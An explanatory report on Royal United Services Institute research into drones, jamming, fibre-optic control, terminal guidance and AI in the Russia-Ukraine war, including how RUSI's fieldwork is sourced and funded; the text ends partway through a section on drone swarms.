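# The Royal United Services Institute on drones, autonomy and AI in the Russia-Ukraine war

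## Who studies the war at RUSI, and how do they know what they report?

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) is a British defence and security think tank with offices at 61 Whitehall in London. The Duke of Wellington founded it in 1831, and it has held a Royal Charter since 1860. Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, RUSI researchers have repeatedly returned to Ukraine, interviewed its soldiers and published accounts of how both armies fight. Drones and drone jamming take up a growing share of that work. The researchers address much of it to NATO armies, which are deciding what to buy and how to train.

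RUSI is a registered charity. In March 2025 it employed 118 people, 66 of them researchers, and had issued more than 100 publications over the previous year, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees* (2025). RUSI "adopts no corporate view", as its *Funding* statement puts it, and opinions belong to the researchers who hold them. Findings about drones are therefore those of individual authors at the time of publication, and RUSI's authors do not always agree.

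Jack Watling, Senior Research Fellow for Applied Military Sciences, has written or co-written most of the fieldwork on the ground war. He works closely with the Ukrainian forces, and with the British military on how it plans to fight, according to RUSI's *Dr Jack Watling* profile. His frequent co-author Nick Reynolds is a research fellow in land warfare. Justin Bronk covers air power and technology. His subjects include fast jets, Russian and Chinese ground-based air defences and uncrewed combat aircraft, according to RUSI's *Justin Bronk* page, and he also teaches at the Royal Norwegian Air Force Academy. Robert Tollast joined the land warfare team after working as a journalist, including as a military affairs reporter at *The National* in Abu Dhabi, according to RUSI's *Robert Tollast* page. RUSI's *Military Sciences* staff list names Noah Sylvia as Research Fellow for "C4ISR and Emerging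 Tech". C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, or how an army gathers information and turns it into orders.

### The reports

RUSI's publications on the war have had different aims at different stages:

- **November 2022:** Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, set out what both sides had planned, what happened up to July 2022 and what NATO militaries should learn from it.
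- **May 2023:** Watling and Reynolds (2023), in *Meatgrinder*, asked how Russian tactics had changed after the losses of the first year.
- **October 2024:** RUSI and the Open Source Centre, a research group that works from publicly available data, traced Russia's artillery supply chain in *Ore to Ordnance* to find where governments could disrupt it.
- **February 2025:** Watling and Reynolds, in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, surveyed what had changed in the fighting during 2024 and where foreign military aid could improve.
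- **October 2025:** Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, asked how an army can still attack on a battlefield full of drones.

### Some basics

A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, which military papers usually call a UAV or UAS. Many drones carry only cameras. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot steers into the target using live video from its camera. A one-way attack drone, such as Russia's Geran-2, has a much longer range and explodes when it reaches its target.

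Electronic warfare is the use of radio signals to find, jam or deceive an enemy's communications, navigation and sensors. An ordinary FPV drone needs one radio link to send its video back and another to receive commands, so jamming either link can leave the pilot blind or the drone out of control. In spring 2023 Watling and Reynolds reported that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, used mostly against drones.

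Combined arms means using infantry, armour, artillery, drones and other forces together, so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Infantry can clear a trench but cannot easily cross open ground unless artillery forces the defenders to take cover, and tanks need engineers to get them through a minefield. Watling describes the established version as concentrating all of these at one point, surprising the enemy and breaking up the defence before it can react. Ukraine trained for this in 2023, but its offensive failed. Watling argues that drones and other sensors have made surprise difficult, and that precise weapons now pick off parts of the combination while the force is still approaching. If the defender destroys the mine-clearing vehicles first, the tanks behind them have no way through. Even a force that breaks in tends to outrun its supplies, since the defender can hit the routes behind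 it.

The line of contact, where the two armies' forward positions face each other, was roughly 1,200 km long in 2023. "Line" has since become a loose term. Ukrainian officers described to Watling a contested zone, usually about 15 km across, in which both sides have troops. A "middle battle area" extends about 30 km beyond it, and enemy artillery and drones there can strike into the zone. The officers call everything further back the "deep". It contains reserves, supply hubs and industrial targets that cannot affect the fight yet but may later.

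### How the fieldwork works

The 2022 report rests on unusual evidence, even by RUSI's standards. Two of its four authors, Lieutenant General Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi and Oleksandr Danylyuk, took part in Ukraine's strategic and operational decisions during the war. The other two, Watling and Reynolds, worked in Ukraine in six different months of that year. The Ukrainian General Staff gave them access to its operational data, but they could not publish a good deal of it. Ukrainian loss figures, for instance, helped them judge which tactics worked but remained secret. The report has no citations. Zabrodskyi and colleagues call it "methodologically problematic" and ask readers to treat it as testimony. They published anyway because Ukraine's partners were already making decisions about weapons and training, and the evidence would be of little use to those partners by the time it could be released.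 In *Lessons from Ukraine the West should learn*, Stephen Hoadley (2022) welcomed the report as a valuable insight into the Ukrainian view of the war, and passed on Zabrodskyi and colleagues' warning that they had been unable to verify all of the material independently.

*Meatgrinder* is easier to weigh, because readers can see roughly how many people support a claim. Watling and Reynolds name ten brigades whose members they interviewed in April and May 2023, and their footnotes identify individual sources by letter, post and often unit. They cite eight interviewees on how many small Russian assault teams advance at once, but only two for the more serious claim that Russian troops had shot their own men who were trying to retreat. They add that these incidents looked sporadic rather than systematic. They compared the interviews with public imagery and with what Ukraine's foreign partners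 had observed. To avoid generalizing from anecdotes, they reported mainly points on which soldiers from different sectors agreed. They acknowledge that combining many accounts can make Russian tactics look more uniform and deliberate than they were.

Watling and Reynolds's February 2025 report no longer names the units they visited. It draws on trips in November 2024 and January 2025 to two air assault brigades, a marine brigade, a mechanised brigade, a jaeger (light infantry) brigade and some assault units, all on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts and none in the southern sectors. They fairly describe it as "a series of field notes" and recommend reading it alongside other analysis. Visits to so few units can show how a tactic works and that several units have met it, but not how common it is across the whole front.

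Watling chose units differently for his October 2025 study, looking for those that had done disproportionately well. Besides routine contact with brigades holding the line, he observed three assault regiments or battalions, two dedicated drone regiments and two non-standard brigades that were trying out new equipment. He also spoke to people at every level from platoon to operational command, and to the defence ministry offices that handle innovation and testing. He states that most Ukrainian units do not fight the way these do. He chose them because he thinks NATO should be preparing its best forces to retake ground from Russia in 2028, and the habits of Ukraine's third or fourth echelon, worn down by a long defence, may be a poor model for that.

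A sample of successful units cannot show what caused their success. These units may win because of how they combine drones, armour and infantry, but they may also have better recruits or commanders, or priority for equipment. Other units may have tried the same methods and failed. Watling's outline of an attack, in about seven phases over five to ten days, is his own synthesis of what several officers told him in varying terms, and he notes that it is not doctrine. It is good evidence of what capable officers think works. Readers would need to know how often such attacks fail and how heavy the losses are to test it, and Watling withholds the names of the units and the planning figures for equipment to protect current and future operations.

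Repeated access lets RUSI's researchers see how the fighting changes, which a single visit would not. In 2023 Watling and Reynolds described Russian teams of two to five poorly trained men who walked towards Ukrainian positions and skirmished, often until they were killed, so that others could see where the fire came from. In 2025 Watling again found groups of two to five, but they now crept forward under sheeting that hides body heat, carrying several days' supplies. A command post followed them by drone and directed them by radio to a hiding place near the Ukrainian line.

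The same passage illustrates how RUSI learns about the Russian side. Watling based his account of the infiltration tactics on footage he reviewed in Ukraine in June and August 2025. For Russian patterns of fire and radio emission, he and a Ukrainian brigade's planning staff went through several months of the brigade's data. For attempts to breach minefields, he used records that the Ukrainian General Staff's lessons department had collected. These sources are far better than soldiers' memories, but they still show Russian forces as Ukrainian sensors detect them and Ukrainian officers interpret them. They are much more reliable on what Russian troops do than on why they do it or what their commanders believe is working. There are exceptions, such as the account of the 2022 invasion plan, for which Zabrodskyi and colleagues had copies of captured orders to a range of Russian units.

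Ukraine has an interest in what RUSI's researchers write, because it depends on weapons from governments that read their work. The researchers also openly take Ukraine's side. Watling and Reynolds hoped *Meatgrinder* would show where foreign support could do most to help Ukraine liberate its land. They left out Ukrainian tactics and refused to discuss the prospects of Ukraine's coming offensive, because doing so could have helped Russia. A reader in May 2023 therefore got a detailed picture of the Russian defences but very little about whether Ukraine could get through them.

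That kind of silence seems to be a bigger problem than flattery. In October 2025 Watling openly criticised his hosts. He said that Ukraine had relied on drones to make up for shortages of other weapons and recruits, that the lack of men had left gaps Russian infantry could slip through, and that having fewer kinds of weapon made Ukraine easier for Russia to counter. No government would have chosen those points to promote itself, though some Ukrainian commanders agreed with him, which may have made them easier to publish.

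### Who pays

RUSI had a gross income of £16.6 million in the year to March 2025, 74% of it from research. RUSI says it receives no core government funding, meaning no general grant to keep it running, but it does paid work for governments. In the year to March 2024, it received £1.57 million from government contracts and £0.81 million from government grants, together about 13% of its income, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*.

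The British Army pays RUSI for research and analysis under a £410,500 contract, awarded without competition and running from April 2025 to March 2027, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's register of public contracts. This provides a little over 1% of RUSI's income each year. Under the contract, the Ministry of Defence's *Army Futures Geopolitical and Front Line Research and Analysis*, RUSI normally owns what it writes and the Army is free to use it. For highly sensitive work, the ministry can take ownership and control disclosure, so the Army may see findings that the public does not. The contract was in force when Watling published his October 2025 paper, but that is not evidence that it funded the paper.

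Arms companies contribute too. RUSI counts Airbus, Babcock, BAE Systems, Leonardo and Lockheed Martin among its leading organisational members, alongside the Ministry of Defence. Babcock and the defence technology company Helsing sponsored RUSI's 2026 Land Warfare Conference, a partnership with the British Army. Declassified UK, an investigative outlet critical of British military policy, reported that the US State Department was RUSI's second-largest funder in 2020–21, giving between £500,000 and £999,000, and that the Foreign Office, the British Army and BAE Systems each contributed up to £500,000. Those figures predate the full-scale invasion, and they bear on RUSI's independence but are not evidence of errors in its reporting from Ukraine.

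RUSI says that it chooses its own topics and turns down money incompatible with its independence, and that its managers and trustees oversee this. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. It is hard to see how a sponsor would gain from a distorted account of what a Russian infantryman carries. Advice on what Western armies should buy is more exposed to sponsors' influence, although the sponsors' interests differ. BAE Systems sells artillery and armoured vehicles, while Helsing sells attack drones.

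## What do drones achieve, and where do they fall short?

In February 2025, Watling and Reynolds reported that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target. They still credited small drones with 60 to 70% of the Russian systems that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

Drones achieve what they do mostly because there are so many of them. Ukraine built more than two million FPV drones in 2024, according to a figure from President Volodymyr Zelensky that Justin Bronk quoted in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (2025). Even if pilots flew only half of them and only a fifth of those reached their targets, that would be 200,000 in a year. FPV drones are also cheap enough to use against a single soldier or a supply buggy, targets that would rarely have justified firing a missile or risking revealing a gun's position.

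Drones' share of the damage also depends on how much other weapons fire. When Ukraine's artillery cannot fire because it is short of shells, that share rises even though the drones are no more effective.

FPV drones are less likely to succeed against armoured vehicles. Of 100 sent, 20 to 40 reach the target, and fewer than half of those destroy it, so each kill takes more than five drones at the higher hit rate and more than ten at the lower. The other hits still count towards the 60 to 70% figure because it includes damage. A tank with a broken track is out of that day's attack but may return later. Ukrainian intelligence assessments that Watling reviewed in June 2025 put the number of Russian guns destroyed by drones at about half of what Ukraine publicly claimed, because Russian crews recover and repair many of them. He also met a Ukrainian platoon that had kept four captured Russian tanks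 running for over a year while taking between two and 12 hits per operation.

Drones appear to have become more important since then. In 2026 The Kyiv Independent put their share of all battlefield casualties at around 80%, though this is a share of people and can't be compared directly with the earlier count of equipment. Ukraine's defence ministry attributed 302,000 Russian casualties to drones between January and late October, or about 30,000 a month (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). RUSI's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, published in November 2026, gives Watling's estimate of total Russian casualties as more than 35,000 a month. These figures are consistent, but Ukraine has an interest in high counts of Russian losses, and Watling's estimate may not be independent of Ukraine's counts.

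Drones also deter the use of tanks, an effect that casualty counts do not measure. Watling reported that Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front in the first 24 days of August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. Russia has since brought some armour back for deliberate attacks. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank platoon commander said that tanks no longer enter open fields and that his own stays hidden under netting.

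### Where artillery does better

FPV drones do not fly in bad weather, and they carry too little explosive for many targets. Troops can shoot them down, jam those that depend on radio, or protect a position with nets and overhead cover. FPV pilots also need nearly instant video. Watling notes that a pilot will probably crash with a two-second delay, whereas the driver of a slow uncrewed ground vehicle can cope. Weather was still a problem in November 2026, when Watling thought Russia might make some progress simply because late-autumn conditions would make Ukrainian drones less efficient.

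Watling and Reynolds report that Ukrainian pilots spent hours immobilising one tank with FPV drones, while elsewhere five guided artillery shells knocked out three tanks in two minutes. Two episodes can't establish an average, but they show why a commander facing an armoured attack might prefer the shells. Tanks that keep moving for several hours may be inside the position before drones stop them.

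According to Bronk, Ukrainian commanders prize anti-tank missiles, ordinary artillery and BONUS shells, whose submunitions seek out armoured vehicles, because these respond faster and stop vehicles more reliably than FPV drones. He considers FPV drones better suited to steady attrition along a static front, where an hour's delay matters less and it is more useful for a weapon to be plentiful.

Artillery also often relies on drones to find targets, and some drones mark them with a laser for guided shells. Watling considers constant observation of the battlefield, rather than any drone's warhead, the most transformative element of the war. Pilots he watched could see far more targets than they could hit. Senior officers in Ukraine's drone regiments told him that the country uses FPV drones very inefficiently because it lacks alternatives. Their view carries some weight because their units depend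 on the weapon's reputation.

Russia, which began the invasion with far more artillery, reached a similar mix by adding drones, guided shells and glide bombs as Ukrainian forces dispersed. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike*, conclude that these weapons complement Russian artillery and have not replaced it. They cite a Ukrainian unit that suffered 80% casualties in four days without seeing Russian soldiers. A survivor said that FPV drones came first, and that mortars and artillery followed if the drones did not get through.

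Bronk points out that Russian troops meet Ukrainian drones after minefields have slowed them and the threat of artillery and missiles has forced them to spread out. Drones are credited with the kills, but the 60 to 70% figure also doesn't measure how many they would make without those other weapons.

### The hunt for drone pilots

An FPV pilot has to stay still while flying, and a reconnaissance drone team may have to move up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment. Both give off signals that an enemy can trace. Watling says an enemy can find and strike even a pilot who controls the drone through a fibre-optic cable.

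Russia set up the Rubicon Centre of Advanced Unmanned Technologies in summer 2024. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans say the unit has unusual freedom to invent its own tactics and puts much of its effort into finding Ukrainian drones and their pilots. It also attacks jammers, drone-detecting radars, communications equipment and supply routes, up to 40 km behind the front. When these losses force Ukraine to pull its jammers and detectors back, Russian drones can reach the pilots more easily.

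Rubicon destroyed 70% of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade, according to a 2025 Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty investigation cited by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans. That brigade may have been an especially bad case, but Bronk also reported that casualties among Ukrainian drone operators rose rapidly through the spring and summer of 2025, as Russian forces located their hiding places and hit them with artillery, glide bombs and drones.

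Pilots respond by moving back, which shortens their drones' reach beyond the front by the same distance. Watling found from Ukrainian military statistics that most FPV kills in 2025 happened within 3 km either side of the forward Ukrainian positions. Ukraine's full range of drones can attack Russian forces across a belt about 30 km deep, but the cheap FPV drones make most of their kills in a much narrower strip.

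The hunt has not given Russia lasting control of the air just above the front. By May 2026 Ukraine had regained an overall drone advantage, according to *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation.

### How the better Ukrainian units attack

The units that Watling studied in 2025 do not treat drones as a substitute for the rest of an army. Their attacks use drones to make it possible for infantry and armour to cross the last stretch of ground. In outline, the seven phases he describes are:

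| Phase | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Survey | Push back enemy reconnaissance, then locate the guns, air defences, jammers, pilots and supply routes that support the defenders |
| Isolate | Cut the defenders off from that support and from fresh troops and supplies |
| Degrade | Wear down the positions in the chosen sector while the enemy cannot easily replace losses |
| Fix | Stop the defenders from moving, so that what the attackers have learned about them stays true |
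| Suppress | Keep the defenders from firing effectively as the assault begins |
| Close and destroy | Send infantry and armoured vehicles to clear the positions |
| Consolidate | Replace the assault troops with fresh infantry and prepare for a counterattack |

The first three phases take one or two days each. The commander then waits for good conditions and carries out the next three in quick succession. Isolation does not have to be complete. According to Watling, it works once the defender uses up as much in getting men and supplies into the sector as they add to its strength.

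Drones carry out much of the first four phases but play a smaller role in the assault itself. The attackers jam heavily to protect their troops, which also disrupts their own FPV drones. They also prefer to attack in bad weather, which hampers drones on both sides but still lets artillery hit known positions. Armoured vehicles shield the infantry from fragments and draw fire away from them. Watling reports that a suitably modified vehicle can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. This helps explain why these units still use tanks, while units on most of the front keep theirs hidden.

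Ukrainian officers put losses in successful attacks of this kind at about 5% in favourable terrain and 10% in unfavourable terrain. Losses in failed assaults without the method were as high as 50%. Watling cautions in a footnote that the figures come from two commanders who developed and applied these tactics, and that the sample is small.

The comparison is also unfair, because it compares successes with the method to failures without it. Any successful attack is likely to involve fewer losses than a failed one. A fairer test would compare all attacks made with and without the method, including those that commanders called off. Watling argues that being able to stop at any phase keeps casualties low. That is plausible, but an attack abandoned on the third day has still used up drones, shells and time without taking any ground. The loss rates are best read as what two experienced commanders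 believe they achieved.

Later reports make the general approach look less like a local exception. In May 2026 ISW observed that Ukrainian forces were bringing back limited mechanised attacks. By November Watling described small, successful counterattacks along the front and a growing capacity for combined arms in some formations. He thought larger gains would depend on building reserves and on closer coordination between Ukraine's ground forces and its separate drone forces. Neither account gives the loss rates needed to check the two commanders' figures.

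### Long-range drones

Far behind the front, a drone can be useful even if it never reaches its target. In RUSI's *Four Years On*, written in summer 2026, Bronk describes how Russia launched several massed strikes a week through most of 2025 and 2026. A strike generally opens with many hundreds of one-way attack drones and decoys, which probe Ukraine's defences and force its crews to reveal themselves and use up ammunition. Tens of cruise missiles and a smaller number of ballistic missiles follow. If Ukraine uses expensive interceptors on decoys, it has fewer left to fire at the missiles.

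Ukraine therefore tries to stop the drones cheaply. It has spread machine guns, anti-aircraft guns, shoulder-fired missiles and thousands of small interceptor drones in deep belts behind the front and the border. According to Bronk, these defences now account for most of the Geran drones and Gerbera decoys that Ukraine brings down. Each team covers only a small area, so the belts need many people. Russian industry makes more than 6,000 one-way attack drones a month. Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS) counted 5,744 long-range drones launched at Ukrainian cities and infrastructure in June 2026, and found that Russia tends to keep one pattern of attack for three to six months before changing it.

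Ukraine's campaign works similarly, and RUSI's accounts of its success rate appear to disagree. In February 2025, Watling and Reynolds reported a high success rate for Ukrainian long-range drones, at very high expenditure. Later that year, Bronk wrote that only a small fraction usually reached their targets, and in summer 2026 he wrote that a handful out of hundreds usually did.

Figures published since then support Bronk's view of how many drones arrive. About 10% of deep strikes hit their targets, according to a RUSI study of Russian air defence reported in Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025). The Ukrainian news site dev.ua, reporting on the same study, wrote that Ukraine might launch 100 to 150 drones at a well-protected site for about ten to arrive, at $20,000 to $80,000 per drone. Ten arrivals would cost between $2 million and $12 million.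 In August 2026 the Associated Press cited Watling for a lower rate of 5 to 9%, according to *Ukraine uses saturation tactics against Russian air defences*.

A Ukrainian officer in the long-range drone force gave a much higher figure of 20 to 30%, according to Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses*. Even by his estimate, at least 70% of the drones fail. His figure may be higher because he was counting a different mix of targets. Russia cannot defend every site, and a drone sent at an unprotected depot has a better chance than one sent at a ring of missile launchers. He also had a reason to present his force's work favourably.

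Watling and Reynolds can still be right if success means a damaged target. By that measure, a raid that loses 140 of 150 drones but sets a refinery on fire has succeeded, even though it has failed if success means the share of drones that get through. A few drones can be enough because, as Bronk himself explains, oil and gas sites are numerous, highly flammable and hard to protect, so even a light warhead can do major damage. Marcel Plichta, in a *RUSI Journal* study of Ukrainian strikes from June 2022 to January 2025, found that the drones imposed severe costs on Russia despite being vulnerable to air defence.

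The damage has since grown. Strikes in spring 2026 removed about a quarter of Russia's refining capacity, according to Reuters reporting cited by Defence Blog. In October Stanimir Dobrev wrote in RUSI's *Ukraine Has Imposed a Kerosene Shortage on Russia* that more than a third of Russia's international airports had fuel supply problems.

Bronk says in The Independent's *How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026) that Russia has moved air defences inland to protect refineries and factories, which leaves fewer nearer the front to stop attacks on its army's supply routes. Even drones that Russia shoots down over distant refineries may therefore help others to hit trucks in Crimea.

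Small warheads limit what drones can do against hardened targets. Ukraine attacks these targets by sending drones to exhaust the air defences, followed by cruise missiles or heavier drones. Despite the damage in Russia, Watling judged in November 2026 that Russia had the advantage in the exchange of long-range strikes, because Ukraine's infrastructure was less resilient, spare parts were short and Ukraine had fewer interceptors than a year earlier.

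### Jet-powered drones and the "rapid iteration trap"

Part of Russia's advantage came from a change of engine. Robert Tollast traced the contest between Russian drones and Ukrainian air defences in RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* on 25 November 2026, after interviewing people who work in Ukrainian air defence. Russia adopted the cheap, propeller-driven Geran-2 in late 2022, while struggling to replace its cruise missiles. From about 2024 Ukraine adapted racing-drone technology into interceptors that cost a fraction as much as the cheapest air defence missile. Russia added rear-facing cameras, decoys, new warheads and better resistance to jamming. Ukraine made its interceptors fly faster and higher, and by September 2025 interceptors had brought down 150 drones from a single salvo of 800.

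Then Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered weapons, which Tollast regards as small cruise missiles. The cheap interceptors were so much slower that they were unlikely to catch them. Watling adds that the new weapons cruise too high for those interceptors.

Tollast's "rapid iteration trap" is the danger of focusing so much on improving the answer to the current threat that one misses the next. In early 2025, analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms warned that Russia was about to jump ahead, but they went unheeded, and most of the effort still went into stopping propeller-driven drones. Frequent small improvements had produced a much better interceptor of the same basic kind, but catching jet-powered drones required a different kind. Tollast argues that how fast a country can make such a change depends on engineering capacity it has spent years building. In his view, Russia's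 jets came from a long industrial strategy, although they looked like a quick adaptation. He does not conclude that Ukraine's fast methods failed, and he thinks most NATO armies are far too slow.

At first, Ukraine was stopping only about 60% of Russia's jet-powered drones, compared with more than 90% of propeller-driven ones, according to Smart and Pfarrer (2026) in the September newsletter article *Russia’s New Jet Drones Are Four Times Harder to Stop*. They estimate that Russia launched about 2,800 jet-powered drones in August, up from 1,500 in July. By late October the interception rate was improving, although disruption to the Starlink satellite network threatened that progress, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

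On 6 December, less than two weeks after Tollast's article, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces were now shooting down 80% of the jets (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" for the air defence forces. If both figures are right, the share that gets through has halved since September, which weakens any suggestion that Ukraine could not counter the jets. Tollast's point about cheap interceptors may still hold, because Ukraine could have shot down many of the jets with more expensive missiles that it also needs against cruise and ballistic attacks.

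## Has jamming pushed the war towards autonomy and AI?

Jamming has given both armies a strong reason to build drones that depend less on radio, and some of those drones now steer themselves for part of the flight. However, one of the most important ways to counter jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot by cable, which leaves the pilot fully in control. In November 2026, RUSI's researchers still described AI in Ukraine as a set of narrow tools.

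### What jamming attacks

A jammer drowns out a signal by sending noise to the receiver on the same frequency. Satellite navigation signals such as GPS are very weak by the time they reach a drone, so they are easy to jam. An enemy can also send false signals that make the drone miscalculate its position. The pilot's control signal gets easier to jam as the drone flies away from the pilot and towards the enemy's jammers. The video feed is harder to jam because its receiver is near the pilot. Bronk and Watling (2024), in *Mass Precision Strike*, note that many drones can therefore keep sending data after they stop receiving commands. A reconnaissance drone may still be useful then, but an FPV pilot can no longer steer the drone.

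Better radios help drones resist jamming by hopping rapidly between frequencies, accepting commands from only one direction, or relaying them through another drone that is closer than the jammer. These features make drones more expensive, and some specialist jammers can follow the frequency changes. Bronk and Watling estimated that a drone's software, sensors and radios needed updating every six to 12 weeks to stay effective.

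Early in the war Ukraine had few such protections. It lost 90% of the drones it used between February and July 2022, according to Zabrodskyi and colleagues. Watling wrote in The Spectator that electronic warfare caused most of these losses, and that the average quadcopter lasted three flights and the average fixed-wing drone six. Some drones came back but had failed to locate a target because of jamming. Watling and Reynolds reported that by spring 2023 Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and that Ukrainian forces believed every Russian frontline infantry platoon had at least one device for jamming or hijacking drones.

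These figures can't show whether jamming later became less effective. The 90% figure includes drones that had already completed several missions. The later finding, that 60 to 80% of FPV drones failed to reach their targets, covers single-use drones, which are destroyed even when they hit their targets.

Jamming also disrupts the side that does it, because it blocks friendly receivers on the same frequency. In 2022 Russian units rarely coordinated their jamming with other activities, so they had to take turns using systems that should have worked together. A year later, Watling and Reynolds found that Russian jamming crews still had little interest in coordinating. An army that blocks every satellite navigation system can't use them either, so Bronk and Watling expected such jamming to be rare. In 2025 Watling found that even within a single Ukrainian platoon, vehicle-mounted jammers could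 interfere with the platoon's own radios. He warned that poor coordination can cause an operation to fail.

A drone that needs no radio link is therefore attractive because it has no link for the enemy to cut, and because friendly troops can jam more freely while it is flying.

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin glass fibre that carries commands from the pilot and sends video back. The pilot finds the target and steers the drone all the way to it, so this method involves no autonomy.

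These drones first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, according to Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Ukraine had just invaded Russia's Kursk region and was supplying its troops there along a single route from Sumy to Sudzha. The route was an ideal place for Russia to try the new weapon because Russian pilots knew where Ukrainian vehicles had to pass.

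In September 2025 Russian forces began attaching fibre-optic cable to the cheaply made Molniya-2 drone, and ISW thought this would probably lead to many more cable-controlled drones. One Russian military blogger claimed a range of up to 20 km, and another claimed that developers had fitted a 40 km cable. Pilots may not regularly hit targets at the full length of the cable.

Fibre-optic drones are slower and less manoeuvrable than radio-controlled ones, which makes them easier to shoot down, according to The National's *Russia to unleash fibre optic drone weapon to penetrate Ukraine lines* (2025), a news report on RUSI analysis. The fibre reflects sunlight, which may give away the pilot's position, and most of it comes from China. Each drone also needs a trained pilot for the whole flight, so there is still a reason to pursue autonomy even where cable has solved the jamming problem.

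### Navigation by camera and terrain

Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its starting point, speed and direction. Small errors build up, so it needs to check its position against its surroundings. One method compares the camera's view of rivers, roads and forests with a stored map. Another uses a laser to measure the rise and fall of the ground and matches that to the map.

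People choose the target and usually the route before launch, and the software works out where the drone is and keeps it on course. Some drones instead home in on radio emissions, such as those from a radar. These come closer to finding their own targets, although people still decide in advance what kind of transmitter to look for.

Bronk and Watling explained in 2024 why none of these methods works everywhere. Terrain matching can fail in low cloud or over snow or flat, featureless ground. Even in good conditions, it tends to be accurate enough to bring a drone over its target but not to hit it precisely. Adding another sensor for the final approach makes the drone heavier and more expensive.

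Ukrainian experience in 2025 supported much of this. Watling calls drones that navigate this way without a pilot "powered bombs". The units he interviewed said these drones had a low success rate, were easy to intercept and often carried too little explosive to destroy the target. They still found large salvos useful for exposing and exhausting air defences, provided the drones are cheap and plentiful. Both sides use long-range drones in much the same way.

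### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance, or "pixel lock", steers a drone through the last part of its flight, when it is closest to the enemy's jammers and may be too low to keep a clear radio path to its pilot. The pilot selects a target in the video, and software then follows that part of the image and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. The pilot still decides whether to attack, but can't correct the drone or call it off once the link is lost.

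Russia had automated terminal guidance on its Lancet attack drones by the end of 2023, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans. Lancet crews usually worked with a second drone that found the target, relayed the signal and then watched the strike, so even with the final dive automated, people still did most of the searching.

In February 2025 Watling and Reynolds credited both fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance with defeating jamming. In October Watling reported that Ukrainian operators were unenthusiastic about terminal guidance. An experienced weapons officer in a drone regiment told him, "My pilots would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed". The officer said it greatly reduced effectiveness except against certain targets. According to Watling, the prevailing view was that terminal guidance helped against air defence systems, other drones and electronic warfare antennas,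 which have fairly regular outlines.

The two reports can both be right. Pixel lock can defeat jamming and still be worse than a good pilot with a working video feed, which is the comparison the officer was making. If jamming has cut the feed, the alternative is usually a lost drone, so even a mediocre automatic approach is an improvement.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported much more favourable figures in its 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It said that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised success rates from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Ukrainian forces could then often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

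CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have products to sell. Its starting rate of 10–20% is also low. If Watling and Reynolds are right that 20–40% of FPV drones were already reaching their targets, a rise to 70–80% would multiply the rate by roughly two to four, compared with as much as eight on CSIS's figures.

The meaning of "success" matters too. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target. That may be good enough against a truck, but a tank can survive a hit in the wrong place. The software also helps novices most, and CSIS says that soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day. Watling's source was speaking for pilots in a specialist regiment, who have less to gain from it.

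Terminal guidance appears to have become more common since then. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the number it built that year. In November 2026, Noah Sylvia wrote in RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* that Ukrainian systems frequently use machine vision to identify and track objects.

There is less evidence that the software works better. In October 2026 Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service quoted an enthusiastic description of AI that spots a target a kilometre away, before the person using it can see it, and guides the drone with a square on the screen. That is a more positive account than Watling heard a year earlier, but CSIS had already given one kilometre as the average range in combat, up from 300 metres, so the distance is not new. In September the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Without GPS and constant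 communication* (2026) that AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

None of these accounts compares hit rates with and without the software for similar drones flown by the same unit against similar targets. Until someone publishes such figures, the October 2025 criticism is best treated as dated but not refuted.

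Sources also disagree about camouflage. Bronk and Watling warned in 2024 that decoys and camouflage could fool image recognition if no person was checking it. CSIS reported that software could detect some tricks that deceive the human eye, but only if developers kept updating it with recent battlefield images.

### Swarms

In a true swarm, drones share information and react to one another in flight. In 2024, Bronk and Watling used the term for groups of at least four drones, and thought that much of the enthusiasm for swarms ignored the cost. They complained that writers often credit a quadcopter costing about $2,500 with abilities that are unlikely to be possible for less than about $80,000.

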